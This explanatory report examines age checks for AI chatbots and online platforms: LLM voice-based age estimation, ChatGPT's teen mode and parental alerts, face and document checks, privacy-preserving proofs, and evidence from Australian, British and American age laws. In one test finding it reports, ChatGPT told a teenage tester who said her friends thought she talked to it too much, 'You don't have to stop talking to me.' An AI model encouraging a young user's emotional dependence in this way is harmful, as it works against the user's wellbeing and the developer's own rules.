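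The models answered "yes" between 2.5% and 42.5% of the time. The lowest rate came from an OpenAI model given clips of about 30 seconds, and the highest came from the same model after the researchers cut those clips to six seconds. The models judged age less accurately from transcripts than from sound. Given only the text of the longer clips, the Google and OpenAI models each placed more than half of the 8- to 11-year-olds over 13. Many voice products still turn speech into text before the model receives it, which discards pitch and other acoustic evidence of age.

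An error rate per answer also understates how many children would get through if they could try again. In tests with background noise, Google's model was wrong in 6.1% of its answers. But it gave 27 answers for each child, and 67.9% of the children received at least one "over 13".

How a product handles refusals matters just as much. The OpenAI model often declined to answer about the six-second clips. If a product treated each refusal as a sign of a child, 14.7% of all checks would wrongly let a child through, compared with 80.1% if it treated each refusal as a sign of an adult.

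Some failures were unrelated to the models' judgement. A fault in a software library garbled the recordings before they reached Google's model, which still returned confident estimates, averaging 36.8 years for children whose average age was 7.4. OpenAI retired its model during the study, and the replacement refused every yes-or-no question about age. Neither failure produced an error message, so a company that had tested its age check only once might not have noticed that it had stopped working.

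Stewart and colleagues brought the error rate below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and recording by treating a speaker as over 13 only when the model's classification and its numerical age estimate both supported that. They also note that purpose-built classifiers can sort children's voices into age groups fairly accurately. Because every speaker was a child, the study could not measure how many adults these checks would wrongly restrict.

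### What teen mode changes

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features, rather than a separate model. ChatGPT turns these on for users it treats as 13 to 17. A filter that teenagers cannot switch off reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. ChatGPT for Teens also refuses sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) also describes reminders to take a break and a Study Mode that guides students through homework without simply supplying the answer.

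A provider can make some changes in the model itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model that OpenAI released in September, says the company trained the model to follow rules for teenage users. When the model has been told or can assume that a user is under 18, it should not present itself as a substitute for real-world relationships. The principle behind these rules, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, is to put teenagers' safety first even when it conflicts with other goals.

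A 2025 test gives some idea of the behaviour these rules are meant to correct. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse to ChatGPT's model through a developer interface. It judged 638 of 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to Commbox's *Fake friend*. But the developer interface bypasses protections in the ChatGPT app, and the test predates age prediction and the current teen mode.

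The Youth AI Safety Institute made a closer comparison. It tested teenagers' accounts in July and early August 2026, then repeated the same prompts after the new mode arrived, using more than 4,000 prompts in total. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult more often than before, but it became less likely to direct them to specific help. Among prompts that the Institute's clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, Fowler reports. Referrals to a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

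The Institute's assessment also found that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted crisis referrals. This figure is milder presumably because it counts other kinds of referral besides hotlines. The assessment rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

Teen mode may not have caused the decline. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the first round of tests and the October report, so the underlying model may have changed as well. However, in OpenAI's own tests, published in the model's system card, Astra does better than its predecessor in all six categories of teen safety, including self-harm and emotional reliance.

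These results can both be right. OpenAI measured whether replies followed its rules for teenagers, using difficult examples and with the protections switched on. The Institute also checked whether the teenager was told where to get help. A reply can avoid saying anything dangerous about self-harm and still fail to mention a crisis line.

Emotional dependence seems to be the hardest behaviour to change. Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT should not encourage it in teenagers, yet Fowler reports that answers in conversations about friendship were no better after the launch. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to the chatbot too much, ChatGPT replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That reply is harder for a classifier to recognise as a problem than explicit sexual content, because the same sentence would be harmless in many other conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's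 *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* notes that teenagers can also make the chatbot's style warmer and more enthusiastic.

### Long conversations and parental alerts

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Education Week (2025) that guardrails become harder for a company to impose the longer a single chat continues. OpenAI has tried to address a related difficulty, which is that some conversations about self-harm and violence reveal danger only when read as a whole. Its system card reports that Astra handles such cases significantly better than earlier models. OpenAI also tested a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from separate conversations.

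OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can set the hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and when Study Mode is on by default, and can manage settings such as memory. Parents cannot read the conversations. OpenAI notifies them only in what it calls "limited high-risk situations", which since August 2026 have included signs of an eating disorder.

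The Institute's testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account and talked openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, spent 15 minutes discussing hurting herself. In a 30-minute chat on another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to end her life. Other conversations lasted an hour. None of these conversations triggered an alert to a parent account. The Institute received four alerts across all its testing, each for an account with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics.

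OpenAI later disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That delay could explain some of the failures, though Fowler says others occurred well after that period.

The pattern suggests that alerts depend more on accumulated evidence than on the severity of one conversation. A plausible reason is to limit false alerts. If 0.15% of the 10 million minors in the earlier example showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, the share that OpenAI reported for its users in general, that would be 15,000 minors. A danger classifier that flagged 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would send 13,500 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones.

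Waiting for several signs before alerting a parent would prevent many of those false alarms, but a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time may not trigger an alert. A provider could miss fewer of these cases by sending an alert after a single explicit statement of a plan, while still requiring more evidence when the signs are ambiguous.

Many parents probably expect something more responsive. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) showed 24 parents 12 invented exchanges, including one in which a child asks about climbing on the roof to see the stars. Most of the parents wanted to be notified immediately when their child raised a sensitive or worrying topic. In *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Torney says that parents who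 take OpenAI's announcements at face value will believe the chatbot will alert them if their child is in trouble. Parents who rely on that may supervise their child less closely than parents who were promised no alerts.

### What other providers do

Character.AI chose a much stricter rule. In October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would identify users under 18 and bar them from open-ended conversations with its customisable chatbots. It also promised them a separate experience, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025).

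Mistakes about a user's age have worse consequences under a ban than under a teen mode, so the way the company checks age matters a great deal. Megan Garcia called the company's age-verification plan meaningless unless it explained how the checks would work. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, objected that an age limit doesn't change the incentives behind the product's design, and that some adults are susceptible to the same manipulation.

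Google gives parents more say over whether a child can use the chatbot at all, by letting them switch Gemini on or off through its Family Link service. Driscoll and colleagues found that most parental controls from large technology companies are similarly coarse. Parents can block Microsoft's Copilot, for example, or Apple's own AI features and its ChatGPT extension. Google also has versions of Gemini for under-13s and for teenagers. Common Sense Media rated the under-13 version "High Risk" (*Youth AI Safety Institute*).

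Stewart and colleagues note that Meta, like OpenAI, now uses age prediction to decide which safeguards apply. Meta also has separate types of social media accounts for preteens and teenagers, so it may already have an age for a user who opens its assistant from one of them. The Irvine researchers used Meta AI without logging in, so Meta had no such account information for them.

Anthropic's terms in 2025 restricted its chatbot, Claude, to adults. This avoids the need to design a teen mode, but a teenager who uses Claude anyway has only the protections that apply to everyone. Common Sense Media tested how several chatbots, including Claude, respond to teenagers seeking emotional support. Its report, *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but still could not safely handle the full range of mental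 health conditions, from continuing anxiety and depression to acute crises.

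## What can an identity document or a face scan establish?

An adult whom ChatGPT has mistakenly put in teen mode can get the full version back by passing an age check run by Persona, an outside company. Such a check has to show that somebody is old enough and that the same person is using the chatbot. Most methods are better at establishing age than at confirming who is using the chatbot.

### From the evidence to a yes or a no

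A document check starts with a photograph of a passport or driving licence. Software reads the birth date, looks for signs of forgery and works out whether the holder is over 18. If the check also needs to establish that the document belongs to the user, the software compares a selfie with the picture on the document. The checker then sends the provider a yes or a no, which the provider records against the account.

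Only some document checks include a selfie, according to *X-rated Compliance Theater* (Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari, 2026), a study of age checks on European pornographic sites. Without the selfie, the check shows only that the user had access to an adult's document.

Record-based checks rely on a decision that another company has already made, as when a bank vouches for a customer's age. In weaker versions, the user makes a tiny credit card payment or enters a code from a text message, and the service assumes that whoever has the card or phone is probably an adult. Some services use the age of an email account. None of these checks involves a face scan, and in a family the person holding the phone may not be its owner.

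Regulators disagree about whether such evidence is good enough. Of the European rules that Lavermicocca and colleagues compare, only the guidance from Britain's Ofcom accepts phone and email evidence. The German criteria do not accept phone, email or credit card evidence.

With a national digital ID, a state official checks the person's identity once, and the holder later unlocks the ID, typically with a PIN, to confirm their age. Lavermicocca and colleagues consider these systems strong against fraud, but point out that the existing ones were not designed to prove age without leaving a record that can be traced to the user.

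Facial age estimation needs no existing record of the person. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a person's age from a selfie, and software compares the estimate with a threshold. The service can then delete the picture. Face recognition, by contrast, compares two photographs to see whether they show the same person.

| Check | What a "yes" shows about age | What it shows about the user |
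|---|---|---|
| Document alone | The person named on it is over 18, if it is genuine | Had access to the document |
| Document and selfie | The same | Resembled the document's photograph at the time of the check |
| Face estimation | The face looks older than the threshold | Was in front of the camera at the time of the check |
| Bank login | The bank's customer is over 18 | Could log in to the account |
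| Card payment, text message or email account | The holder is probably an adult | Had access to the card, phone or inbox |
| National digital ID | The registered holder is over 18 | Could unlock the ID |

OpenAI stops predicting an account's age once Persona has confirmed that the user is an adult, so ChatGPT will keep treating the account as an adult's even if a teenager later uses it. OpenAI could keep predicting age after the check. Some adults would then have to prove their age twice, but the company would still have its only means of noticing that the user had changed.

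### How wrong are face estimates?

NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs a continuing public test of software that estimates age from a photograph of a face, and developers anywhere can enter. In 2014 the most accurate program was wrong by 4.3 years on average on a set of visa photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), the NIST report on the current test, puts the best average error on the same photographs at 3.1 years.

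For an age check, the more important measure is how often the software mistakes a minor for an adult. The report's August 2025 update gives the share of people under a legal age limit whom each program judged to be 25 or older. The best of 33 programs made this mistake for 1.9% of 17-year-olds and the worst for 52.2%. Among 14-year-olds, the range was 0.1% to 24.6%. A law that permits "face estimation" without further requirements therefore permits products with very different error rates.

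Product rankings change quickly. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May 2026 a program from the German company Dermalog wrongly passed 1.7% of minors at the 25 threshold, give or take a percentage point, which was the lowest rate. In the 2025 results, two earlier Dermalog programs had passed 13% and 15% of 17-year-olds.

Age is probably harder to estimate from selfies than from most of NIST's photographs, which officials took for visas, immigration files and arrest records. The closest match to selfies is a set of webcam pictures from border crossings, which have lower contrast and more heads turned to the side. The latest program from the age-checking company Yoti estimated that 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or older in photographs from immigration offices, and 19.7% in the webcam pictures. For the program with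 the lowest error for girls, the figure rose only from 0.9% to 1.3%. NIST did not test deliberate attempts to deceive the software.

Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial tested products on live users, most of them schoolchildren. The trial's *Part D* (2025) gives average results for several vendors' products, which were set to admit anyone who appeared to have reached the age limit.

| Age limit | Below the limit but admitted | Old enough but refused |
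|---|---|---|
| 13 | 45% of 10-year-olds, 63% of 12-year-olds | 24% of 13-year-olds, 10% of 14-year-olds |
| 16 | 38% of 13-year-olds, 73% of 15-year-olds | 14% of 16-year-olds, 9% of 17-year-olds |

At the limit of 16, the products admitted 73% of 15-year-olds and 86% of 16-year-olds, so they barely distinguished between the two. The trial left out two vendors whose products did consistently badly at that limit, and including them would have made these averages worse. The same volume states that systems with a limit of 13 reliably reject 11- and 12-year-olds, but its own results show that they admitted 47% of 11-year-olds and 63% of 12-year-olds.

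Persona also took part. Its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years depending on the group tested, and its accuracy varied most for children under 13.

### What a buffer age does

The usual remedy is a buffer age, a threshold set higher than the legal limit. Suppose an adults-only chatbot admits anyone whose estimated age is at least 18. Many 17-year-olds will get in, because a small overestimate is enough. If the threshold is raised to 21, fewer of them will pass, but a 19-year-old who looks 19 will also fail and have to show a document. An example in the Australian trial adds a lower limit. The service accepts people who look 21 or older, rejects those who look under 15, and sends everyone in between to another check.

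According to the trial, hardly any minors pass an 18+ check once the threshold reaches 21 or 22. But in NIST's 2025 results, every program passed at least 10% of 17-year-olds when the threshold was below 22. The table shows results at higher thresholds for one of the most accurate programs, made by the company Regula.

| Estimate required | 17-year-olds who pass | Adults sent to another check | Adults who really are below that age |
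|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | Just under 10% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 18.5% |

The two adult columns assume equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71, as Hanaoka and colleagues do. The last column shows the share of adults a *perfect* estimator would send to another check, which is 13.0% because seven of those 54 ages are below 25. Regula's program sends almost the same share. Better software can therefore let fewer minors through, or make a smaller buffer safe, but it cannot spare young adults the extra check as long as the buffer stays the same.

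The extra checks fall almost entirely on people just over the age limit. With a threshold of 25, Regula's program sends 96% of 18-year-olds and 88% of 20-year-olds to another check. A chatbot with mostly young users would send far more than 13% of its adult users to another check.

Buffers are harder to use at lower age limits. At 18, the people who need another check are mainly young adults, many of whom have a document. At 13, the trial suggests admitting only those who look at least 16, so a typical 13- to 15-year-old would need another check. Many of them have no document, and the practical alternative is a parent's consent.

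### Who bears the errors

NIST uses region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. One program from Innovatrics estimated that 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa were 25 or older, compared with 2% of girls born in Eastern Europe and 1.4% of those born in East Asia. It made the same error for 2% of boys born in East Africa. The gap between girls was smaller with Regula's program, which made the error for 7% of those born in East Africa and 2% or less of those in each of the other two groups.

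In these results, the girls whom the face software misjudges get in too easily, so on a chatbot they would lose the teen protections. People often worry about the opposite problem, that biased software will shut some groups out.

In the Australian trial, the average error in estimated age was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years for those with the darkest. The trial's report treats this gap as acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", an American test for employment discrimination that tolerates differences of up to 20%. But an average error does not show whether the software guesses too high or too low, or how many people end up on the wrong side of an age limit. The report suggests looking next at how often each group wrongly passes. The trial also found no consistent sign of worse results for First Nations users, but it tested too few of them to be sure.

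*ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*, a Biometric Update report on the February 2026 results, says the gaps are narrowing in the newest programs. It gives a best average error of 2.5 years for South Asian women. Still, a provider cannot simply buy whichever program ranks first, because the rankings change with the threshold, the image resolution and the mix of people tested (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*).

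### Is estimation from images a folly?

*The Folly of AI for Age Verification* (McIlroy-Young, 2025) predicts that image-based age checks will be easy to get around and will misjudge minorities and poorer users more often than others. The paper contains no measurements of age estimation and instead argues by analogy with face recognition and online exam-monitoring software, both of which still have trouble with darker skin after years of work on the problem.

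McIlroy-Young expects the same causes to affect age estimation. Training photographs represent some groups poorly, and people with cheap cameras or bad lighting send images unlike those the model learned from. People's appearances also change after the model is trained, and even a new hairstyle can affect its accuracy. McIlroy-Young concludes that it would be hard to fix these problems for less than it costs to check government ID.

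The findings of the Australian trial, which covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, were much more favourable. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* calls age assurance "practical and achievable", but says no single solution suits every case. The trial's main report, *Part A*, says that age checks can be private, robust and effective.

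The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British organisation that certifies age-check products, ran the trial and published its report. It draws its customers from the industry it was assessing, and the report mentions the organisation's own certification as one way vendors had validated their products. John Pane, who chairs the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over the preliminary findings. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report Released*, the group says the evidence contradicted some of the preliminary report's "technology friendly claims". The evidence also contradicts the final report's statement about 11- and 12-year-olds.

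NIST's results support McIlroy-Young's prediction about bias for many programs, although the narrowing gaps suggest that bias is easier to reduce than the analogy implies. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that the kinds of check they tested on adult sites were vulnerable to circumvention, including by cheap, widely available attacks. *Part C*, the trial's volume on document checks, was more positive and described vendors' cybersecurity as strong but in need of continuous monitoring.

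The two sides disagree less about accuracy than their conclusions suggest. McIlroy-Young objects to estimation used alone, and the trial's report also says that estimation cannot enforce an exact age limit unless the service accepts some errors or adds a buffer, with another method for people the buffer catches. Used that way, a face scan spares most people over 30 from showing a document, but it does little for an 18-year-old and is a poor basis for telling a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old.

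### Proving an age without giving a name

Ordinary identity checks create a record of who wanted to use what. "Double anonymity" is meant to prevent this by hiding the user's identity from the site and the site's identity from the checker. Lavermicocca and colleagues found that the French and Italian rules for pornographic sites require at least one option of this kind, while other European authorities treat it as a goal or good practice.

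A simple version uses a paper ticket with a code printed on it. A customer shows ID in a shop, buys the ticket and enters the code on a website. The shop assistant doesn't know where the customer will use the code, and the website's operator doesn't know who bought it.

The European Commission's age verification app does something similar electronically. Its main steps would look like this for an adults-only chatbot:

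1. The user proves their age once to an approved issuer, for instance with a national digital ID. The issuer learns who the user is.
2. The issuer sends the app a certificate that says "over 18" and contains no name or birth date. It carries a digital signature, a number that only the issuer can produce but anyone can check.
3. The user opens the chatbot's site, which asks for proof of age, and approves the request in the app.
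4. The app sends the proof directly to the site. The site checks the signature without contacting the issuer.
5. The site lets the user in.

Each certificate has a unique signature, so two sites that received the same certificate could tell that they had the same visitor. The app's design prevents this by using each certificate only once. But a site could still send the certificate back to the issuer, which could look up the person it was made for. Single-use certificates alone don't prevent this, so the user has to trust the site and the issuer not to cooperate.

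A zero-knowledge proof removes the need for that trust. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, Ana wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls are different colours, one red and one green. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess. She would be right half the time, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red.

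In an age check, the phone proves mathematically that it holds an over-18 certificate with a valid signature from the issuer. It does this in a single message, without revealing the signature. The proof looks different every time, so the site receives nothing that the issuer could recognise, even if the two compare records. The Commission's design allows for such proofs alongside single-use certificates.

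Chatbot users would get only part of the benefit of double anonymity. A chatbot's provider often has the user's email address, payment details and months of conversation, so it may know who the user is even if the age check was anonymous. Even without an account, technical data about a connection can make people traceable again, as Lavermicocca and colleagues note. But the issuer would still not find out that someone wants to use a companion chatbot.

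### What cryptography leaves unsolved

An anonymous proof shows that a phone holds an adult's certificate, but not that the adult is holding the phone, so people can lend or sell proofs. Anonymity also makes lending and selling harder to detect. If a site cannot tell whether two proofs come from the same person, it cannot notice that one adult's certificate is letting in 50 teenagers.

The app's makers can tie a certificate to one phone, or require a fingerprint or face scan before each use. Lavermicocca and colleagues warn that such ties can make users identifiable again. France instead limits sharing by forbidding pornographic sites to attach the result of a check to an account. This prevents people from passing on an account that stays verified, but adults have to prove their age more often. Repeated checks are reasonable on a site people visit anonymously, but they would soon become a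 nuisance on a chatbot that someone uses 20 times a day.

The first enrolment is another weak point. If the issuer accepts a false document, or a genuine one that belongs to somebody else, every later proof will be mathematically valid but wrong. The cryptography protects the answer on its way to the site, but it cannot correct an error in the original check.

According to the Australian trial, First Nations people, recent migrants and young people are less likely to have official ID, and face estimation is a way to include them. But the trial also concluded that a face estimate is too uncertain to support a reusable digital credential. Such credentials, the most private kind of check, therefore depend on documents that these people may lack.

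An 18-year-old without a passport or driving licence is in the worst position. With a threshold of 25, even Regula's program would almost always send them to a document check, and an app like the Commission's would require the same missing documents at enrolment. A bank might be able to vouch for a customer it has already identified. Otherwise, if ChatGPT's age prediction has flagged their account, they may stay in teen mode until the prediction changes, and a chatbot that admits only verified adults would not let them in.

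## What happened when earlier laws made platforms check ages?

Even a face scan that does well in tests can't protect a teenager if the platform never requires one or the teenager goes to a site that doesn't. Laws already in force give some idea of how often that happens. Australia has set a minimum age for social media accounts, and Britain and many American states require pornography sites to check ages.

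Supporters and critics of these laws often cite different outcomes, such as accounts removed, use reduced, exposure to harmful material reduced or harm reduced. A figure for one does not establish another. A platform may close a child's account while the child keeps watching its videos without one. A child may spend less time on the platform but see just as much harmful material, or see less of it and feel no better.

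### Australia's age limit for social media accounts

Since 10 December 2025, large social media platforms in Australia have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from holding accounts. The regulator, eSafety, judged that the rule covered ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty, but platforms risk fines of up to A$99 million, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026). The rule covers only accounts, so children may still watch what platforms show to logged-out users.

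Platforms had removed 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 310,000 others by March 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Australia's new social media law beginning to have an impact*. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so the total is a poor guide to how many of them lost access. One child may have had accounts on four platforms and long since stopped using two of them.

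eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) is a better guide. It is the first report of a two-year evaluation that the regulator is running with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. eSafety surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15, along with one parent of each child, shortly before the rule took effect and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
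| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Had used Pinterest, which the rule does not cover | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Used messaging services at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Used social media without their parent knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Of every 100 children, about 52 had an account before the rule. Three months later, 37 of those 52 still had one, 10 were using the platforms without one, only 3 had not used the platforms in the past four weeks, and the other two or so gave unclear answers. Another 5 children who had no account before the rule now had one. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same as before the rule.

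The last row of the table may show an unintended effect. Among parents whose 10- to 12-year-olds used social media, the share who did not know about it rose from 35% to 49%. Some children may have become more secretive, and some parents may have assumed the law had solved the problem. eSafety also suggests that publicity before the rule had made parents unusually attentive at the time of the first survey.

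### Why most children kept their accounts

eSafety asked the 357 children who still had an account how they had kept it, and they could give several reasons. Half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age. Another 37% said their account listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. About 11% had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN (virtual private network), which hides a user's location by routing the connection through another place.

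The regulator blames the platforms for not implementing age checks properly. Its evidence is good but not conclusive, because platforms can predict age from behaviour without asking the user, so some of the children who said nobody had asked may have passed a check without noticing it. According to The Express Tribune, the government's lawyer told Australia's High Court in November 2026 that it was unclear whether the technology was too weak or the platforms had failed to use it. Reddit is challenging the law in that case, and the judges had not ruled when the hearing ended.

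Some failures had little to do with technology. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), the March compliance update from the regulator eSafety, describes platforms that encouraged users who had previously given an age under 16 to try an age check. Some platforms also let children repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. Even an accurate check works badly when children can keep retrying, because small error rates add up, as they did in the speech tests by Stewart and colleagues.

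eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* names Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube as the companies of concern. By November the government was preparing an enforcement lawsuit.

Patchy enforcement also leaves children who comply worse off than their friends. "It's unfair just because I follow the rules I miss out," one teenager told eSafety. Still, the share of children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74%, a much larger drop than the one in actual use. If this drop lasts, it could make staying off social media easier, but it may only reflect months of news coverage.

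### Would use have changed anyway?

eSafety compared the same children at two times, without a group that the rule left alone. The first survey took place at the end of the Australian school year and the second during term. eSafety itself suspects that this explains why children reported doing more homework in the second survey, and it could also explain some of the extra messaging.

In *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem with a regression discontinuity design. Teenagers a few months either side of their 16th birthday are much alike, except that the rule applies only to the younger ones. If the rule works, social media use should be sharply lower just below 16 than just above it. The researchers, at the University of Newcastle in Australia, surveyed 436 teenagers before the rule began and 408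 of them again about three months after.

The estimated gap in daily use at age 16 was 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 92 points in one direction to 83 in the other, which is compatible with almost any effect. The estimate compares 49 teenagers just under 16 with 38 just over. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 45 points, which would be an extraordinarily large effect for any law. Some of the 16-year-olds had also been 15 in December, when platforms began removing accounts, so they may have lost accounts too, which would make the gap look smaller.

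The press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, reported "little evidence" of immediate reductions. That is accurate, but the study provides equally little evidence that there were none, and Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out modest benefits. There are hints of a benefit in the raw figures. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the rule made a difference of 18 percentage points. But the older group included only 100 teenagers, and their use may have grown for reasons that would not have affected 14-year-olds.

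The study does show that access remained easy. More than 86% of the under-16s had used a restricted platform in the previous week, mostly through their own accounts. When platforms did check, the teenagers most often reported being asked to state their age.

The latest results come from July 2026, seven months after the rule began. Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026) describes a survey of 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 by researchers at James Cook University and Deakin University. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 105 had kept or created one, so at least 26 had done both. Daily use was similar to that of a different group surveyed in February 2024. The sample is small and the two surveys are more than two years apart, but the results give no sign that the rule became more effective over time.

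### Britain's age checks on pornography

Britain's Online Safety Act is meant to keep children from seeing harmful material, whether or not they have an account. Sites that publish their own pornography have needed "highly effective" age checks since January 2025. Asking users to type in a birth date does not count. Since July 2025, the duty has also covered sites where users upload pornography and platforms that allow material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

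The largest sites have complied. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) finds age checks on all of the ten most popular pornography sites in Britain and on most of the top 100. Between July and December 2025, 32 sampled services of various kinds completed over 69 million checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months.

Visits to popular pornography sites fell sharply as soon as enforcement began on 25 July, according to The Independent's *UK porn site traffic plunges since age checks*. Barnes and colleagues cite research that puts the reduction at 30% to 50%. But traffic figures mix children with adults, and many adults would rather leave a site than show it a document or their face. British visitors who use a VPN also appear to be in another country, and Ofcom says some sites without checks became more popular. The fall in visits therefore overstates the fall in viewing,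 and it doesn't show how many of the missing visitors were children.

The evidence on children is better. Ofcom's *Children's Passive Online Measurement Pornography services* (2026) tracked the phones, tablets and computers of 701 children aged 8 to 14, with their families' knowledge, between October 2025 and March 2026. Over four weeks, 8% of the children visited a pornography site. Half of these children visited only sites with age checks, while the other half, 4% of the sample, visited at least one site without them and probably saw pornography.

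Nearly two-thirds of the children's visits lasted less than ten seconds and 87% less than thirty, and many children moved quickly from one site to the next. Ofcom thinks they were looking for a site that would let them in. Persistent children could find one, because 47% of the 257 sites they visited had accessible pornography and no age check. Ofcom estimates that people in Britain visit around 20,000 pornography sites, so checks on the top 100 cover only a small share of the sites.

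The study cannot show how much the checks reduced exposure, because Ofcom changed its methods after an earlier round of tracking and does not compare the two. Only five children visited pornography sites in both rounds, and four of them visited more sites in the second. One 14-year-old boy spent 26 minutes on such sites in the first round, all of it on Pornhub. In the second he spent an hour across 25 sites, including 25 minutes on a single site without age checks. Five children are too few to represent the country, and the boy was older by the second round. But his case shows how a check can work on one site and push a determined child towards others that may have weaker controls on content.

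The placement of a check also affected how long children stayed. They spent a total of 11 hours 41 minutes on sites that showed clear but non-pornographic images before asking for an age, 5 hours 39 minutes on sites that showed a blank page until the visitor passed the check, and 6 hours 29 minutes on sites with no checks.

Ofcom's figures probably miss some viewing. On iPhones, turning on a VPN switches off the tracking software, and children who know they are being monitored may behave better than usual. Ofcom also left out of its averages one child who spent almost 16 hours on pornography sites in a month, more than all the other children combined. Even without that child, a tenth of the visitors accounted for 78% of the time spent on the sites. A law could deter most of the children who visit out of curiosity without affecting the few heaviest users.

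Search engines accounted for about 30% of the routes children took to these sites, and 88% of the children who visited one used a smartphone. Ofcom is now asking whether search engines, operating systems and app stores should do more, and will report on app stores by January 2027. Apple introduced age checks for British iPhone and iPad users in March 2026, too late to affect the tracking study. A later round of the study could show whether a control on the device adds anything to the sites' own checks.

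### Who turned to VPNs?

Daily users of VPN apps doubled for a time after the British law took effect, to around 1.5 million, according to the government research paper *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. TechRadar's *Ofcom weighs "further action" on VPNs following Online Safety Act* explains that the figure comes from Apptopia, a company that tracks app use. It covers app users in general, and adults had an obvious reason to use a VPN, since it spared them from proving their age to a pornography site. The surge therefore doesn't prove that children got round the law, though news coverage often treats it as proof.

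Surveys of children suggest a smaller problem. In Ofcom research reported in *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* (PocketGamer.biz), a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, mostly boys and older teenagers. But people also use VPNs for privacy or to get past a school's network filter. When Ofcom asked directly about age checks, 5% of children said they had bypassed one and 16% believed they could. Some children will not have admitted it, so the true rate is probably higher than 5%, but nothing in the survey suggests it is near 25%.

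VPNs were also a minor workaround in Australia. Only 2% to 3% of the under-16s in the Newcastle study used a VPN or similar tool to reach restricted platforms, while 15% to 19% used a fake account and 9% to 29%, depending on age and platform measure, used someone else's account. Many platforms barely checked ages at the time. eSafety points out that children had little need for workarounds, so VPN use could rise if checks became stricter.

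### American pornography laws and the sites that ignore them

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023, and many other states followed. Because the laws started at different times, researchers could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet.

In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025) used Google search data to estimate the effect of state age-verification laws. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. For each state with a law, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other states whose earlier searches had followed the same pattern. They estimated the law's effect as the difference between searches in the real state and in the mix after the law began.

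Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%. Searches for XVideos, the largest that did not, rose by 48.1%, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6%. Total demand may still have fallen, because each percentage starts from a different number of searches. In most of these states, Pornhub's owner complied by blocking all visitors instead of checking their ages, so the study largely shows what people do when a popular site becomes unavailable.

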